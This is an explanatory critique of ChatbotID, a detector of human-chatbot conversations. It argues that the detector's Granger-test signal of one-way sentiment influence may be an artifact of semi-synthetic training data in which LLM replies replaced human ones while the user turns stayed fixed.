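# Whether a Chatbot Detector's Signal Is Real or an Artifact of Semi-Synthetic Training Data

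## What did the detector claim, and how was its training data made?

A chatbot detector is a program that reads a conversation and decides whether both speakers are people or one is run by a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Most detectors of LLM text judge single documents, such as essays or news articles. They have more trouble with conversations, because turns are short and informal, and a person writes half of the text even when the other speaker is a chatbot. In *ChatbotID*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, Yi, Wang and colleagues proposed a detector for conversations that looks at how the speakers influence each other. They argue that two people in a conversation affect each other's moods, whereas a person's mood affects a chatbot's but the chatbot's has no comparable effect on the person.

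Yi and colleagues trained their detector on old conversations between people in which an LLM had rewritten one side, not on recordings of people talking to chatbots. The pattern they found may therefore be a feature of chatbots or an artifact of how they made the conversations.

People are poor at telling chatbots from humans. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of short text chats from an experiment in which a person questioned a human and a machine at the same time. The questioners picked out the human in 54.58% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the machine was told to play an introverted, nerdy college student, they picked out the human only 39.85% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector, got 89.41% of the pairs right.

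Fraud is the usual reason for concern. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional bond over weeks of messages before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For one week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an LLM agent. Compliance with requests was 46% for the agent and 18% for the human operators. The sample is small, but the study also found that popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, because each message looks harmless on its own.

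Yi and colleagues describe their work as the first to address LLM detection in conversation systematically. That is a little generous, since *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) appeared some months before the conference and also uses the structure of a dialogue, including labels for what each message does. ChatbotID differs in its intended signal, the property of a dialogue on which the detector bases its decision. The idea comes from communication accommodation theory, which holds that speakers adjust their style to signal closeness or distance. Earlier research had found that people of unequal power adjust to each other unequally. Yi and colleagues expected a similar imbalance between a chatbot and its user, with the chatbot reacting sensitively to the user but doing less to shape what the user feels next.

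### The Granger test

ChatbotID first converts each message in a dialogue into numbers, using an LLM to score its sentiment and adding simpler measures such as its length. A round is one user message and the reply to it. A dialogue of $T$ rounds therefore gives two sentiment series of $T$ numbers each, one for the user and one for the partner.

The Granger test, a tool from econometrics, asks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond that other series' own past. Suppose the question is whether the mood of speaker $X$ influences the mood of speaker $Y$. A first regression, the restricted one, predicts $Y$ from its own history:

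$$Y_t = \alpha_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k Y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $m$ is the lag, the number of earlier rounds that the prediction may use. The $\alpha$ terms are weights that the regression fits to the data, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error that remains. The second regression, the unrestricted one, adds the history of $X$:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \beta_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \gamma_j X_{t-j} + \eta_t$$

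If $X$ has no bearing on $Y$, the true $\gamma$ weights are zero and the second prediction should be hardly better than the first. But extra variables always shrink the errors somewhat, even irrelevant ones, so the test needs a yardstick for how much shrinkage counts. It sums the squared errors of the two regressions, which gives $SSR_R$ for the restricted one and $SSR_U$ for the unrestricted one, and computes

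$$F = \frac{(SSR_R - SSR_U)/m}{SSR_U/(n - 2m - 1)}$$

with $n = T - m$, the number of rounds available for prediction. The numerator is the improvement per added variable. The denominator is the remaining error, divided by the number of observations left over once the regression has fitted its $2m+1$ weights.

The p-value is the probability of getting an $F$ at least this large if the past of $X$ had no predictive value for $Y$. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. For unrelated series, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5.

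If the history of $X$ cuts the summed squared error from 10 to 7 in a dialogue of 20 rounds, with a lag of 1, then $F$ is about 6.9 and the p-value is about 0.02. The same cut in a dialogue of seven rounds gives an $F$ of 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.34, so the test can miss a fairly strong dependence in a short conversation.

One-way influence here means a statistical pattern in which the user's sentiment predicts the chatbot's, but the chatbot's does not predict the user's. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of chat logs from people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots, uses the same notion of influence but cautions that it reflects dependence over time rather than definite causation. An unobserved factor that drives both speakers could produce the same pattern.

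As printed, these equations also make influence from user to chatbot harder to find than influence the other way. In each round the user writes first and the partner answers, but both messages carry the same index $t$, and the regressions use only earlier rounds. The user-to-partner test therefore leaves out the partner's answer to the user's latest message, while the partner-to-user test includes the user's reaction to the partner's latest message. The code may align the two series differently, but the paper does not discuss this.

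### The result on 200 dialogues

The claim of two distinct patterns starts from 200 dialogues in DailyDialog, an existing dataset of everyday conversations. Yi and colleagues tested sentiment in both directions and averaged the p-values. Between two people, the mean was 0.04 from the first speaker to the second and 0.01 in reverse. With an LLM as the second speaker, the mean was 0.03 from the user to the LLM and 0.45 in reverse. The last figure is close to the 0.5 expected from unconnected series.

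This large contrast appears to match the theory, but the individual numbers are harder to accept because DailyDialog's conversations are short. For *DailyDialog*, Li, Su and colleagues (2017) collected 13,118 tidy written dialogues from websites where learners of English practise everyday conversation. The dialogues average 7.9 turns, or about four per speaker. The $F$ statistic exists only if $n - 2m - 1$ is positive, which requires at least five rounds at a lag of 1 and 17 at a lag of 5, the maximum that Yi and colleagues name. The average DailyDialog conversation is therefore too short for any Granger test.

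Yi and colleagues addressed this by keeping only dialogues above a minimum length, such as 20 turns. If a turn is a single message, 20 turns make ten rounds, which is only enough for a lag of 2. At that length, the dependence must be very strong to produce a significant result. A mean p-value of 0.01 implies that at least four in five dialogues had a p-value below 0.05. Yet Li and colleagues found one of the six basic emotions in only about 17% of DailyDialog's utterances, so one speaker has few changes of mood to pass to the other. Sentiment scores capture finer differences than emotion labels, which may explain part of this discrepancy. Yi and colleagues list their reliance on large-sample approximations as a limitation. The contrast between 0.01 and 0.45 is probably more reliable than any of the four values alone.

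### How the human-chatbot dialogues came about

A detector needs labelled examples of both kinds of conversation. Yi and colleagues took the human-human dialogues from four English datasets. DailyDialog and PersonaChat contain casual talk, and in PersonaChat the participants chat as assigned characters. MultiWOZ and Taskmaster-1 contain practical tasks. In MultiWOZ, one person looks for a restaurant or hotel while another plays the booking system, and Taskmaster-1 includes tasks such as ordering a pizza.

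The human-chatbot dialogues, conversations between a person and an LLM system, rework the same material. They are semi-synthetic, with human text from an existing corpus on one side and LLM text on the other. The DailyDialog conversations with an LLM in the 200-dialogue comparison must also have been made by replacing human text with LLM text, since DailyDialog contains no chatbots.

The procedure goes through a conversation one reply at a time. It keeps the user's first message, $U_1$, discards the human partner's answer and asks an LLM for a new one, $A'_1$. The LLM then receives $U_1$, its own reply $A'_1$ and the user's second message $U_2$, and writes $A'_2$. In general,

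$$A'_t = \mathrm{LLM}(U_1, A'_1, U_2, A'_2, \ldots, A'_{t-1}, U_t)$$

The LLM could therefore base each new reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The prompt also contained the assigned character for PersonaChat and "potentially" the goal of the task for the two task datasets. The user's messages stayed unchanged.

In an invented four-message exchange, Mara writes that she has failed her driving test. Her friend Tom answers that he failed twice, the second time because he drove into the examiner's car. Mara writes that she can't believe he hit the car, and that she feels much better now. Tom offers to practise with her on Sunday. The procedure deletes Tom's first answer and shows the LLM only Mara's opening message. The LLM might reply that it is sorry to hear the news and that many people pass at the second attempt. Mara's second message stays the same,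 so she now refers to a collision that nobody has mentioned and says she feels better for a reason unrelated to the new reply. The LLM then has to write the fourth message in response, perhaps saying that it is glad she feels better. The dialogue goes into the training set with the label "chatbot".

Mara's messages are fixed user turns, meaning a person wrote them to a human partner and they stayed unchanged when an LLM's replies replaced the partner's. They cannot be responses to anything the LLM wrote, which matters for a test of whether the LLM influences the user.

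The advantage of this method is that both versions of a conversation share the user's half, so neither the user's style nor the user's choice of topic can give away the label. Any difference has to come from the replaced side or from how the two sides fit together. Collecting conversations live avoids fixed user turns but takes more labour. In *Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting*, Zhou and Rui (2026) had people converse with LLMs on topics from existing human-human dialogues, so the users could react to what the LLM had written. But they used these conversations mainly for testing, and much of their training data came from conversations between LLMs.

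Yi and colleagues never specify which LLM wrote the replies. The main text has "e.g., Llama-2-Chat 70B or GPT-4", and the appendix has "e.g., specify model like Llama-2-Chat 70B or GPT-4", which looks like an unfilled placeholder. The two models come from different companies, and a detector trained on the output of one might do worse on the other. The paper links to code and data that may identify the model used.

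There is also a problem with the human dialogues. Yi and colleagues write that they took from Taskmaster-1 the written dialogues in which both speakers were human participants, but neither of the two collections that Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Taskmaster-1* fits that description. In the spoken collection, a caller talked to a trained agent who typed the answers. In the written one, which has 7,708 dialogues, a single crowd worker wrote both roles. If ChatbotID used the written collection, each of its human-human dialogues from this source has one author, and any influence between the "speakers" comes from that author's sense of how such a conversation goes.

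### Training

ChatbotID is itself an LLM, which Yi and colleagues trained further on three tasks at once. Each task has a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are and that training tries to reduce. The total is a plain sum:

$$L = L_{class} + L_S + L_G$$

The classification loss, $L_{class}$, measures error on the model's main task, which is to read a dialogue and estimate the probability that the partner is a chatbot. The loss grows as the estimate moves away from the true label.

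The semantic loss, $L_S$, concerns defects in the conversation. A separate LLM reads every training dialogue and marks whether it shows any of four faults: unmet user goals, inconsistent facts, contradictions of common sense, or incoherent reasoning. The prompt directs this LLM to focus on "the suspected chatbot" where it can identify one. ChatbotID is then trained to predict the marks.

The Granger loss, $L_G$, brings influence into the training. For every training dialogue, Yi and colleagues run Granger tests in both directions and on several measures, and record a 1 for each p-value below a threshold such as 0.05 and a 0 for the rest. ChatbotID has to predict these ones and zeros. Yi and colleagues do not list the tests or say how many there are. With a threshold of 0.05, about one test in twenty is significant even for unrelated series. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022),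 which applied Granger tests to hourly data on bots in the online debate about the war in Ukraine, tightened the threshold to allow for the number of tests. Yi and colleagues describe no such correction. The resulting false positives are less serious in a training target than in a scientific finding, since they only add noise to what the model learns.

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about whether the detector still computes Granger tests after training. The abstract describes fusing Granger features with the representation of the text, which suggests that the detector computes the tests for each new conversation. But the equations use the tests only as targets to predict, and according to the section on computing requirements, a decision takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the dialogue through the model. If so, the finished detector doesn't measure influence and instead relies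 on the text alone, having been trained to predict the results of the Granger tests.

### Accuracy on semi-synthetic data

On held-out dialogues of the same semi-synthetic type, ChatbotID was right 82.77% of the time for DailyDialog, 82.23% for PersonaChat, 87.38% for MultiWOZ and 84.6% for Taskmaster-1. Guessing should give about 50%, because every human-chatbot dialogue has a human-human original.

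The 15.92% improvement claimed in the abstract is larger than the detector's lead over the best competitor on any dataset. That lead is about four percentage points on DailyDialog, three on MultiWOZ and six on Taskmaster-1. On PersonaChat it is 0.18 points, well within the variation between runs. The best competitor on PersonaChat, RoBERTa-MPU, is a fine-tuned text classifier that reaches 82.05% accuracy with no component for influence between speakers. At least on that dataset, other cues in the dialogues are enough to achieve nearly the same accuracy.

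Yi and colleagues also trained the detector on DailyDialog alone and tested it on the other three datasets. It still reached 80.59% accuracy on Taskmaster-1, 83.84% on PersonaChat and 82.28% on MultiWOZ, so it did not simply memorise the topics or phrasing of DailyDialog. But all four datasets went through the same replacement procedure, so any artifact of that procedure would carry over between them just as a real property of chatbots would.

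The most direct evidence for the role of influence is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes:

| Losses in training | DailyDialog | PersonaChat | MultiWOZ | Taskmaster-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 63.19% | 67.86% | 69.16% | 66.18% |
| Classification and semantic | 67.58% | 72.73% | 74.71% | 74.35% |
| Classification and Granger | 70.99% | 78.70% | 77.70% | 80.38% |
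| All three | 80.23% | 83.63% | 87.01% | 83.37% |

The Granger loss helps on every dataset, and more than the semantic loss does. (The bottom row differs somewhat from the main results, 80.23% against 82.77% on DailyDialog, and the paper gives no reason.) It is less clear why it helps. If the pattern from the 200 dialogues holds across the training set, the result of the test from partner to user is nearly a second copy of the label, since it is significant when the partner is human and not significant when the partner is an LLM. A model that learns to predict this result gets extra practice at telling the two classes apart, and it may use any cue in the text to do so. Some of the gain may also come from fixing a poorly trained baseline, since the model reached 63.19% on DailyDialog with the classification loss alone, while RoBERTa-MPU reached 78.62%.

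Accuracy also rises steeply with the length of the conversation:

| Turns | DailyDialog | PersonaChat | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.07% | 61.29% | 60.89% |
| 6–10 | 75.88% | 76.90% | 78.96% |
| 10–15 | 83.41% | 84.96% | 84.86% |
| Above 15 | 86.82% | 86.95% | 89.17% |

Yi and colleagues read this rise in accuracy as support for their account, because a pattern of influence needs time to emerge. That is reasonable, and it fits the near-chance accuracy in the shortest group, where a Granger test has almost no data to work with. But longer conversations also contain more odd phrasing, ill-fitting replies and other cues, most of which would produce a similar rise. The rise was less clear in live chats with real AI partners, where Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between length and accuracy for GPTZero, LLM judges or people. However, those chats were adversarial interviews,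 and the longest groups held few examples. It is also unclear where the two shortest groups came from if Yi and colleagues did discard dialogues below about 20 turns. They may have cut longer dialogues short for this comparison.

### Two explanations and three questions

Two explanations fit these results. The first is that one-way influence is a real feature of how people and chatbots talk. The mood of a user's messages carries over into the LLM's replies, but people do not take on the mood of those replies as they would with another person, and the semi-synthetic dialogues reproduce this well enough to train a detector. The second is that the pattern is a construction artifact, meaning that it comes from how the data were made and would not appear in naturally occurring conversations. The user's half of each dialogue was complete before the LLM generated any text, which would explain the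 missing influence on the user. Yi and colleagues reject the second explanation because their detector also reached 79% accuracy on real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

How strong that argument is depends on which of three questions it is meant to answer. The first is whether the detector works, meaning that it separates human-human from human-chatbot dialogues it has not seen before. The second is whether it does so using the claimed signal or a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but isn't the property the classifier is meant to detect. The third is whether the chatbot's sentiment really fails to predict the user's in real conversations, where the user can read the replies and respond to them. A detector could work well through shortcuts even if the claimed signal were absent from real conversations, and the signal could be present in them without affecting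 the detector's decisions.

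## Could the way the data were made produce the one-way pattern?

It could, because the user's half of every semi-synthetic dialogue was complete before the LLM wrote any of the other half. DailyDialog came out in 2017, and the two LLMs that Yi and colleagues name as examples, Llama-2 and GPT-4, came out in 2023. In these dialogues, the LLM's replies therefore had no causal effect on the user's messages, including their mood, however people treat chatbots in real life.

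This doesn't yet determine the result of the Granger test, since a reply can help predict a message it didn't affect. The predictive power that remains after the replacement depends on how closely the new replies resemble the old ones, and a small model makes this precise.

### What the replacement does to the partner's influence

Let $U_t$ be the sentiment of the user's message in round $t$, and $A_t$ the sentiment of the human partner's original reply. Suppose they follow two simple rules:

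$$U_{t+1} = aU_t + bA_t + e_{t+1}$$

$$A_t = cU_t + h_t$$

The weight $a$ is how strongly the user's own mood persists, and $c$ is how closely the partner follows that mood. The weight $b$ is how strongly the partner's reply changes the mood of the user's next message, which is the influence in question. The term $h_t$ is the partner's own contribution, the part of the reply's mood that the mood of the user's latest message does not predict. When Tom answers Mara's news about her driving test with a funny story about his own failure, the cheerfulness he adds belongs to $h_t$. The term $e_{t+1}$ is random variation in the user's mood.

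The LLM's replacement reply follows a rule of the same form, with its own weight and its own contribution:

$$A'_t = c'U_t + h'_t$$

The user's rule stays as it was. It still contains $A_t$ and not $A'_t$, because Mara was answering Tom.

The Granger test from the LLM to the user predicts $U_{t+1}$ from $U_t$ and $A'_t$, here with a lag of 1. To see what weight the regression gives to $A'_t$, substitute the partner's rule into the user's rule:

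$$U_{t+1} = (a + bc)U_t + bh_t + e_{t+1}$$

The regression already has $U_t$, so the only new information in $A'_t$ is $h'_t$. The weight on $A'_t$ is then the covariance of $h'_t$ with $U_{t+1}$, divided by the variance of $h'_t$. If $h_t$ and $h'_t$ are unrelated to $U_t$ and to the user's random variation, only the term $bh_t$ contributes to that covariance, and the weight is

$$\gamma = b\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, h')}{\mathrm{Var}(h')}$$

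With the original partner, the weight would have been $b$. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and the LLM's contributions have the same variance as the original partner's, so that the fraction equals the correlation between them. The measured influence then drops from 0.5 to 0.15 if the correlation is 0.3, and to 0 if the contributions are uncorrelated.

The effect on the test is larger than these weights suggest. The share of the user's next mood that a reply explains, beyond what the user's own last message explains, is proportional to the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the LLM's reply explains only 9% as much as the original partner's reply did. A Granger test would rarely detect a connection that weak in a short conversation.

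Some correlation is likely, since the human partner and the LLM both answered the same message. Mara's opening message calls for sympathy, and most replies to it will be kind. If the LLM's reply is encouraging, then encouragement still comes before Mara's relief, as in the original dialogue, and a regression will show some connection between the two even though she never read the LLM's reply. A sentiment score also leaves out much of what a message contains, such as its topic, and both partners can respond to that. For PersonaChat, the LLM had the same assigned character as the person it replaced. It may also have been trained on some of the original dialogues, since the datasets are public.

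The drop in influence depends on the LLM's replies differing from the human partner's. If they matched, with a correlation of 1, the test would find the full influence of 0.5, even though the user never saw the LLM's text. But the replies would have to match those of that particular partner, so a person's replies could cause the same drop. If someone else had rewritten Tom's answers, perhaps with practical advice in place of the funny story, the correlation would also be below 1 and Mara's messages would also seem less dependent on her partner. Two people's replies may resemble each other more than an LLM's resemble a person's, in which case part of the contrast would come from a real property of LLM text. Even then, the property would concern how LLMs write, not how people react to them.

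### Why the user's influence survives

The LLM did read the user's messages, so the other half of the pattern can remain intact. Since the LLM's next reply follows the user's next message, its rule becomes, for uncorrelated contributions,

$$A'_{t+1} = c'(a + bc)U_t + \text{terms unrelated to } U_t \text{ and } A'_t$$

The weight on the user's earlier message is $c'(a + bc)$, which is positive as long as the LLM picks up the user's mood and that mood lasts from one message to the next. In the original conversation, the corresponding weight was only $ca$, because the regression also included the partner's own previous reply, which accounted for the rest.

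The replacement can therefore make the user look more influential than before. Part of the user's mood came from the original partner, whose replies are no longer in the data, so the regression credits that part to the user. When the LLM tells Mara that it is glad she feels better, it is responding to relief that Tom produced. With $a = 0.3$ and both partners following the user equally closely, at $c = c' = 0.4$, the model gives these weights:

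| Weight in the Granger regression | Human partner | LLM, correlation 0 | LLM, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's last reply on user's next message | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| User's last message on partner's next reply | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In this example, the user's rule for responding to a partner is the same throughout, and the LLM follows the user's mood exactly as the human did. The one-way pattern still appears, so it would appear in semi-synthetic data even if people responded to chatbots exactly as they respond to people.

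Yi and colleagues report the same pattern for 200 DailyDialog conversations. When an LLM replaced the human partner, the mean p-value hardly changed from user to partner, but from partner to user it rose from 0.01 to 0.45.

### Is 0.45 what unconnected series would give?

If the LLM's sentiment had no predictive value and the test were exact, the p-values would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29. The mean of 200 independent p-values would have a standard error of $0.29/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.02. The reported 0.45 is about two and a half standard errors below 0.5, a gap that would occur by chance about once in 70 samples.

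So 0.45 is close to the value for unconnected series but probably not equal to it. The gap may be partly due to sampling error. Yi and colleagues mention 200 dialogues but don't say how many were of each type. If there were 100 of each, the standard error would be 0.03, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one sample in 12, which is unremarkable.

A modest correlation between the original replies and the new ones would also explain the one-way pattern. Suppose the dialogues have ten rounds, the lag is 1, and the human partner's influence is strong enough to give the reported mean p-value of 0.01. By a rough calculation, new replies with a correlation of about 0.25 to the originals would then give a mean p-value near 0.45. This model reproduces both figures without assuming that the user treats humans and chatbots differently.

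The software could also have lowered the average p-values. Yi and colleagues ran their tests with statsmodels, a Python statistics library whose Granger routine returns several p-values for each lag. One set uses the $F$ distribution, as the paper's equations do, and another uses the chi-squared distribution, an approximation that is accurate only for long series. In a dialogue of ten rounds with a lag of 1, the chi-squared p-values for two unconnected series would average about 0.41 instead of 0.5. The routine also tests every lag up to the maximum, and keeping only the smallest p-value would lower the average too. With two independent tests, the smaller p-value averages 0.33. The paper does not explain how the several results for each dialogue were reduced to one number, so it is unclear whether either of these happened.

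The mean also doesn't show how the p-values are distributed. If a tenth of the dialogues had p-values near zero and the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean would again be 0.45. A slight dependence in every dialogue could produce the same mean. The share of dialogues with p-values below 0.05 would help distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report it.

### How much conversation the test needs

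Whether a weak dependence shows up also depends on the length of the dialogue. With $T$ rounds and a lag of $m$, the regression has $T - 3m - 1$ observations left over after fitting its weights, known as degrees of freedom. With very few of them, even a strong dependence is not significant, as the $F$ distribution shows:

| Rounds | Lag | Degrees of freedom | Share of error the partner's history must remove for p < 0.05 |
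|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 86% |
| 17 | 5 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 16 | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 89% |

The error in the last column is what remains after the regression uses the speaker's own history. At a lag of 1, a ten-round dialogue counts as showing influence only if adding the partner's past to the regression removes half of that error.

The statsmodels routine requires at least 17 rounds for a maximum lag of 5. If a researcher requests all lags up to 5 with fewer rounds, the routine stops with an error and returns no results, not even for a lag of 1.

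This requirement is hard to reconcile with the length filter that Yi and colleagues describe, "e.g., 20 turns". If turns are messages, a dialogue at the limit is too short for a test with a maximum lag of 5. If they are rounds, the test works, but a dialogue needs 40 messages, five times the DailyDialog average. The accuracy figures for dialogues of 1–5 turns raise a similar problem, since five rounds leave one degree of freedom and five messages are too few for any test. The Granger results for these dialogues may come from longer versions, or may not exist, since the finished detector doesn't need them.

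How failed tests are handled matters too. The statsmodels routine also stops with an error if one of the series never changes, for instance because a speaker's sentiment score is neutral throughout. This could happen fairly often in DailyDialog, where most messages are unemotional, depending on how fine the scores are. Leaving such dialogues out would select for more emotional conversations. Recording them as "no significant influence" would mix dialogues where the test found nothing with dialogues where it never ran. Yi and colleagues do not say which they did.

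None of this would by itself produce a difference between human and LLM partners, since both versions of a dialogue have the same length. But in short dialogues, a partner's influence can easily become undetectable when it weakens. In the model, if a strong influence of 0.5 shrinks to 0.15, a test on ten rounds would miss the remaining influence in nearly every case.

### Surrogate pairs

Researchers who study interpersonal synchrony, the tendency of people to coordinate their movements or bodily rhythms, often build data in which influence is impossible, because two series can resemble each other even when the people behind them had no contact. *Interpersonal Synchronization of Autonomic Physiology via Mere Visual Contact* mentions two reasons for this: shared properties of the signals, and autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to stay close to its own recent values. A correlation between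 two people's heart rates therefore means little until it is compared with the correlation between strangers.

The usual remedy is to create surrogate pairs, each combining two series from people who did not interact. *Nonverbal synchrony in virtual reality* describes a simple version, based on earlier work by Bernieri, Reznick and Rosenthal. The researchers matched the movements of participant A from one pair with those of participant B from the next. Interaction could not have caused any correlation between the two, so that correlation served as the baseline for the real pairs.

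The closest parallel in text is *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014), a study of whether people repeat each other's grammar in everyday conversation. The researchers kept one speaker's turns in order and replaced each of the partner's turns with a random one from elsewhere in the corpus. In their example, a speaker complains that a woman called Laura never gets off the phone, and the next line is a stranger's question about which language some people speak at home. Even these mismatched turns shared words and grammatical structures, so without this baseline, the overlap in real conversations could easily have been mistaken for imitation. After accounting for shared words, the researchers found that real partners repeated each other's grammar in the next turn less than the random baseline did.

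The semi-synthetic dialogues resemble surrogate pairs only in the partner-to-user direction. They combine a person's messages with replies that the person never received, as a surrogate pair does. The contact from user to partner was real because the LLM read each message before answering, whereas a random turn has no such connection to what came before it.

A random reply shares almost nothing with the one it replaces, while an LLM's reply to the same message shares its topic and often its tone, so the two give different baselines. Synchrony researchers sometimes keep such shared context on purpose. *Interpersonal physiological synchrony in piano ensemble performance* paired each pianist with one from another duo who had played the same piece, so that the baseline included any similarity due to the music. The LLM's replies give a similar matched baseline, which includes the correlation between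 $h$ and $h'$ instead of similarity due to the music. The choice of baseline can affect the result. *Determining synchrony between behavioral time series* (Moulder, Boker and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of building surrogates, and *Identification of movement synchrony* summarises that work as showing that some are more conservative than others.

On this reading, the difference between 0.01 and 0.45 is a difference between real pairs and surrogate pairs. It is decent evidence that the second speaker's mood matters to the first in DailyDialog's human conversations, because the connection mostly disappears when someone else's replies replace the second speaker's. Yi and colleagues instead treat the surrogate value as a measure of how chatbots affect people.

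Experiments on imitation in speech have a related limitation by design. *Stronger Syntactic Alignment in the Presence of an Interlocutor* explains that the partner in such experiments is usually a confederate, an assistant who reads from a script. Only the participant can pick up the other's grammar, so a test for influence in both directions would find it in only one. That result would not show that confederates are immune to other people's grammar. Fixed user turns put the user in the confederate's position, with an earlier conversation as the script.

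### Why the cross-domain tests cannot expose the problem

When Yi and colleagues trained on DailyDialog alone, their detector held up much better on the other datasets than RoBERTa-MPU, the text classifier that had nearly matched it on PersonaChat:

| Test data | ChatbotID, main result | ChatbotID, trained on DailyDialog only | RoBERTa-MPU, main result | RoBERTa-MPU, trained on DailyDialog only |
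|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 82.23% | 83.84% | 82.05% | 73.51% |
| MultiWOZ | 87.38% | 82.28% | 83.24% | 70.99% |
| Taskmaster-1 | 84.6% | 80.59% | 78.7% | 69.35% |

RoBERTa-MPU lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. ChatbotID lost about 4 on Taskmaster-1 and 5 on MultiWOZ, and it did slightly better than before on PersonaChat. This is a real advantage, and it suggests that ChatbotID relies on something the four datasets have in common, which could be a property of chatbots.

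The replacement procedure could explain the transfer between datasets equally well. Casual chat and restaurant bookings differ in topic, in vocabulary and probably in how much the speakers affect each other's moods. In the model, these differences change $a$, $b$ and $c$. But in all four datasets the user's messages were complete before the LLM replied, so the measured influence on the user always shrinks to $b$ times the same kind of fraction. A detector that had learned to recognise dialogues with fixed user turns would transfer easily from DailyDialog to MultiWOZ. It might even transfer better than a detector based on vocabulary, because the vocabulary changes between datasets and the procedure does not.

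Separating the effects of the procedure from those of the chatbot requires testing on human-chatbot dialogues collected in another way. Yi and colleagues report one such test, on real conversations with ChatGPT.

### What remains open

Semi-synthetic data therefore cannot reveal whether chatbots influence their users, though this limitation is not evidence that they do. The data can reveal the user's influence on the chatbot, because the LLM's replies are real responses to the messages it was given. That influence could well appear in live conversations too, although the messages there would be addressed to a chatbot.

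For the other half, let $b^*$ be the weight of a chatbot's reply on the next message of a user who has read it. The equations for the semi-synthetic dialogues do not include $b^*$. If people ignore a chatbot's mood, $b^*$ is 0. If they respond as they would to a person, it equals $b$, and if they are more impressionable with a chatbot, it is larger than $b$. All three cases would produce the same semi-synthetic dialogues and the same p-values, because the users in those dialogues never read the chatbot's replies.

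## What does the test on real conversations show?

Yi and colleagues tested ChatbotID on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. These users read each reply before writing their next message, so WildChat has no fixed user turns. ChatbotID had seen none of these conversations in training and still reached an accuracy of 79.12%. The case against the artifact explanation rests on this experiment, which takes up one paragraph and one table in an appendix. Written out in steps, the argument is:

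1. ChatbotID learned from semi-synthetic dialogues, yet it recognises 79% of real human-chatbot conversations.
2. No other detector in the comparison does as well.
3. ChatbotID recognises these conversations by their one-way influence.
4. If one-way influence were a construction artifact, real conversations would not contain it, and the detector would fail on them.
5. Therefore, one-way influence is "not merely an artifact" and real conversations contain it.

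Yi and colleagues report the results in steps 1 and 2, then state their conclusion. They never argue for steps 3 and 4, which the conclusion requires.

### The conversations in WildChat

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave internet users free access to a chatbot in return for permission to record and publish the conversations. They collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the replies in 76% of the conversations, and GPT-4 wrote them in the other 24%.

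Most of these conversations are short. They average about 2.5 turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. About 41% have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten.

The individual messages, by contrast, are long. The average user message has 296 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average reply has 441, whereas PersonaChat limited participants to 15 words per message. Few WildChat users seem to have come for the small talk that fills DailyDialog. In a sample of 1,000, Zhao and colleagues classed 62% of the opening requests as help with writing, 14% as analysis or explanation and 7% as coding.

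Yi and colleagues do not say how many WildChat conversations they used or how they chose them. The choice could make a large difference. For instance, only 53% of WildChat's turns are in English, while all of ChatbotID's training data is. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), by contrast, documents its selection. It started from the 478,498 English transcripts, dropped immediate refusals and attempts to trick the chatbot into forbidden content, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Yi and colleagues also do not name the release of WildChat they used. A later release runs to July 2025, and according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the later part of it has huge spikes in traffic, much of it not real conversation. That analysis therefore used only conversations from before September 2024.

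### The results

The appendix compares ChatbotID with ten existing detectors of LLM text. The second-best is OUTFOX, which Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) presented as a detector of LLM-written student essays.

| Detector | Accuracy on WildChat |
|---|---|
| ChatbotID | 79.12 ± 1.53% |
| OUTFOX | 78.44 ± 0.60% |
| LLMDet | 69.67 ± 0.90% |
| GECScore | 68.44 ± 0.60% |
| T5-Sentinel | 68.03 ± 1.24% |
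| DeTeCtive | 67.85 ± 0.45% |
| RoBERTa-MPU | 67.68 ± 2.97% |
| COCO | 64.76 ± 0.37% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 62.19 ± 1.05% |
| SeqXGPT | 60.19 ± 1.05% |
| DetectGPT | 58.04 ± 2.62% |

Some of these figures look like copying errors. The entries for OUTFOX and GECScore differ in a single digit, as do those for Fast-DetectGPT and SeqXGPT. DeTeCtive's entry, including the standard deviation, is identical to its Taskmaster-1 result in another table. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but three is a lot for a table of eleven rows.

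### What an accuracy of 79% means here

WildChat contains only human-chatbot dialogues, and Yi and colleagues do not mention adding any human-human dialogues for this test. If they added none, every item in the test set had the same true label, and a detector could err only by calling a chatbot human. The reported accuracy would then be the share of conversations that the detector labelled "chatbot", and a program that always gave that label would score 100% and rank first in the table.

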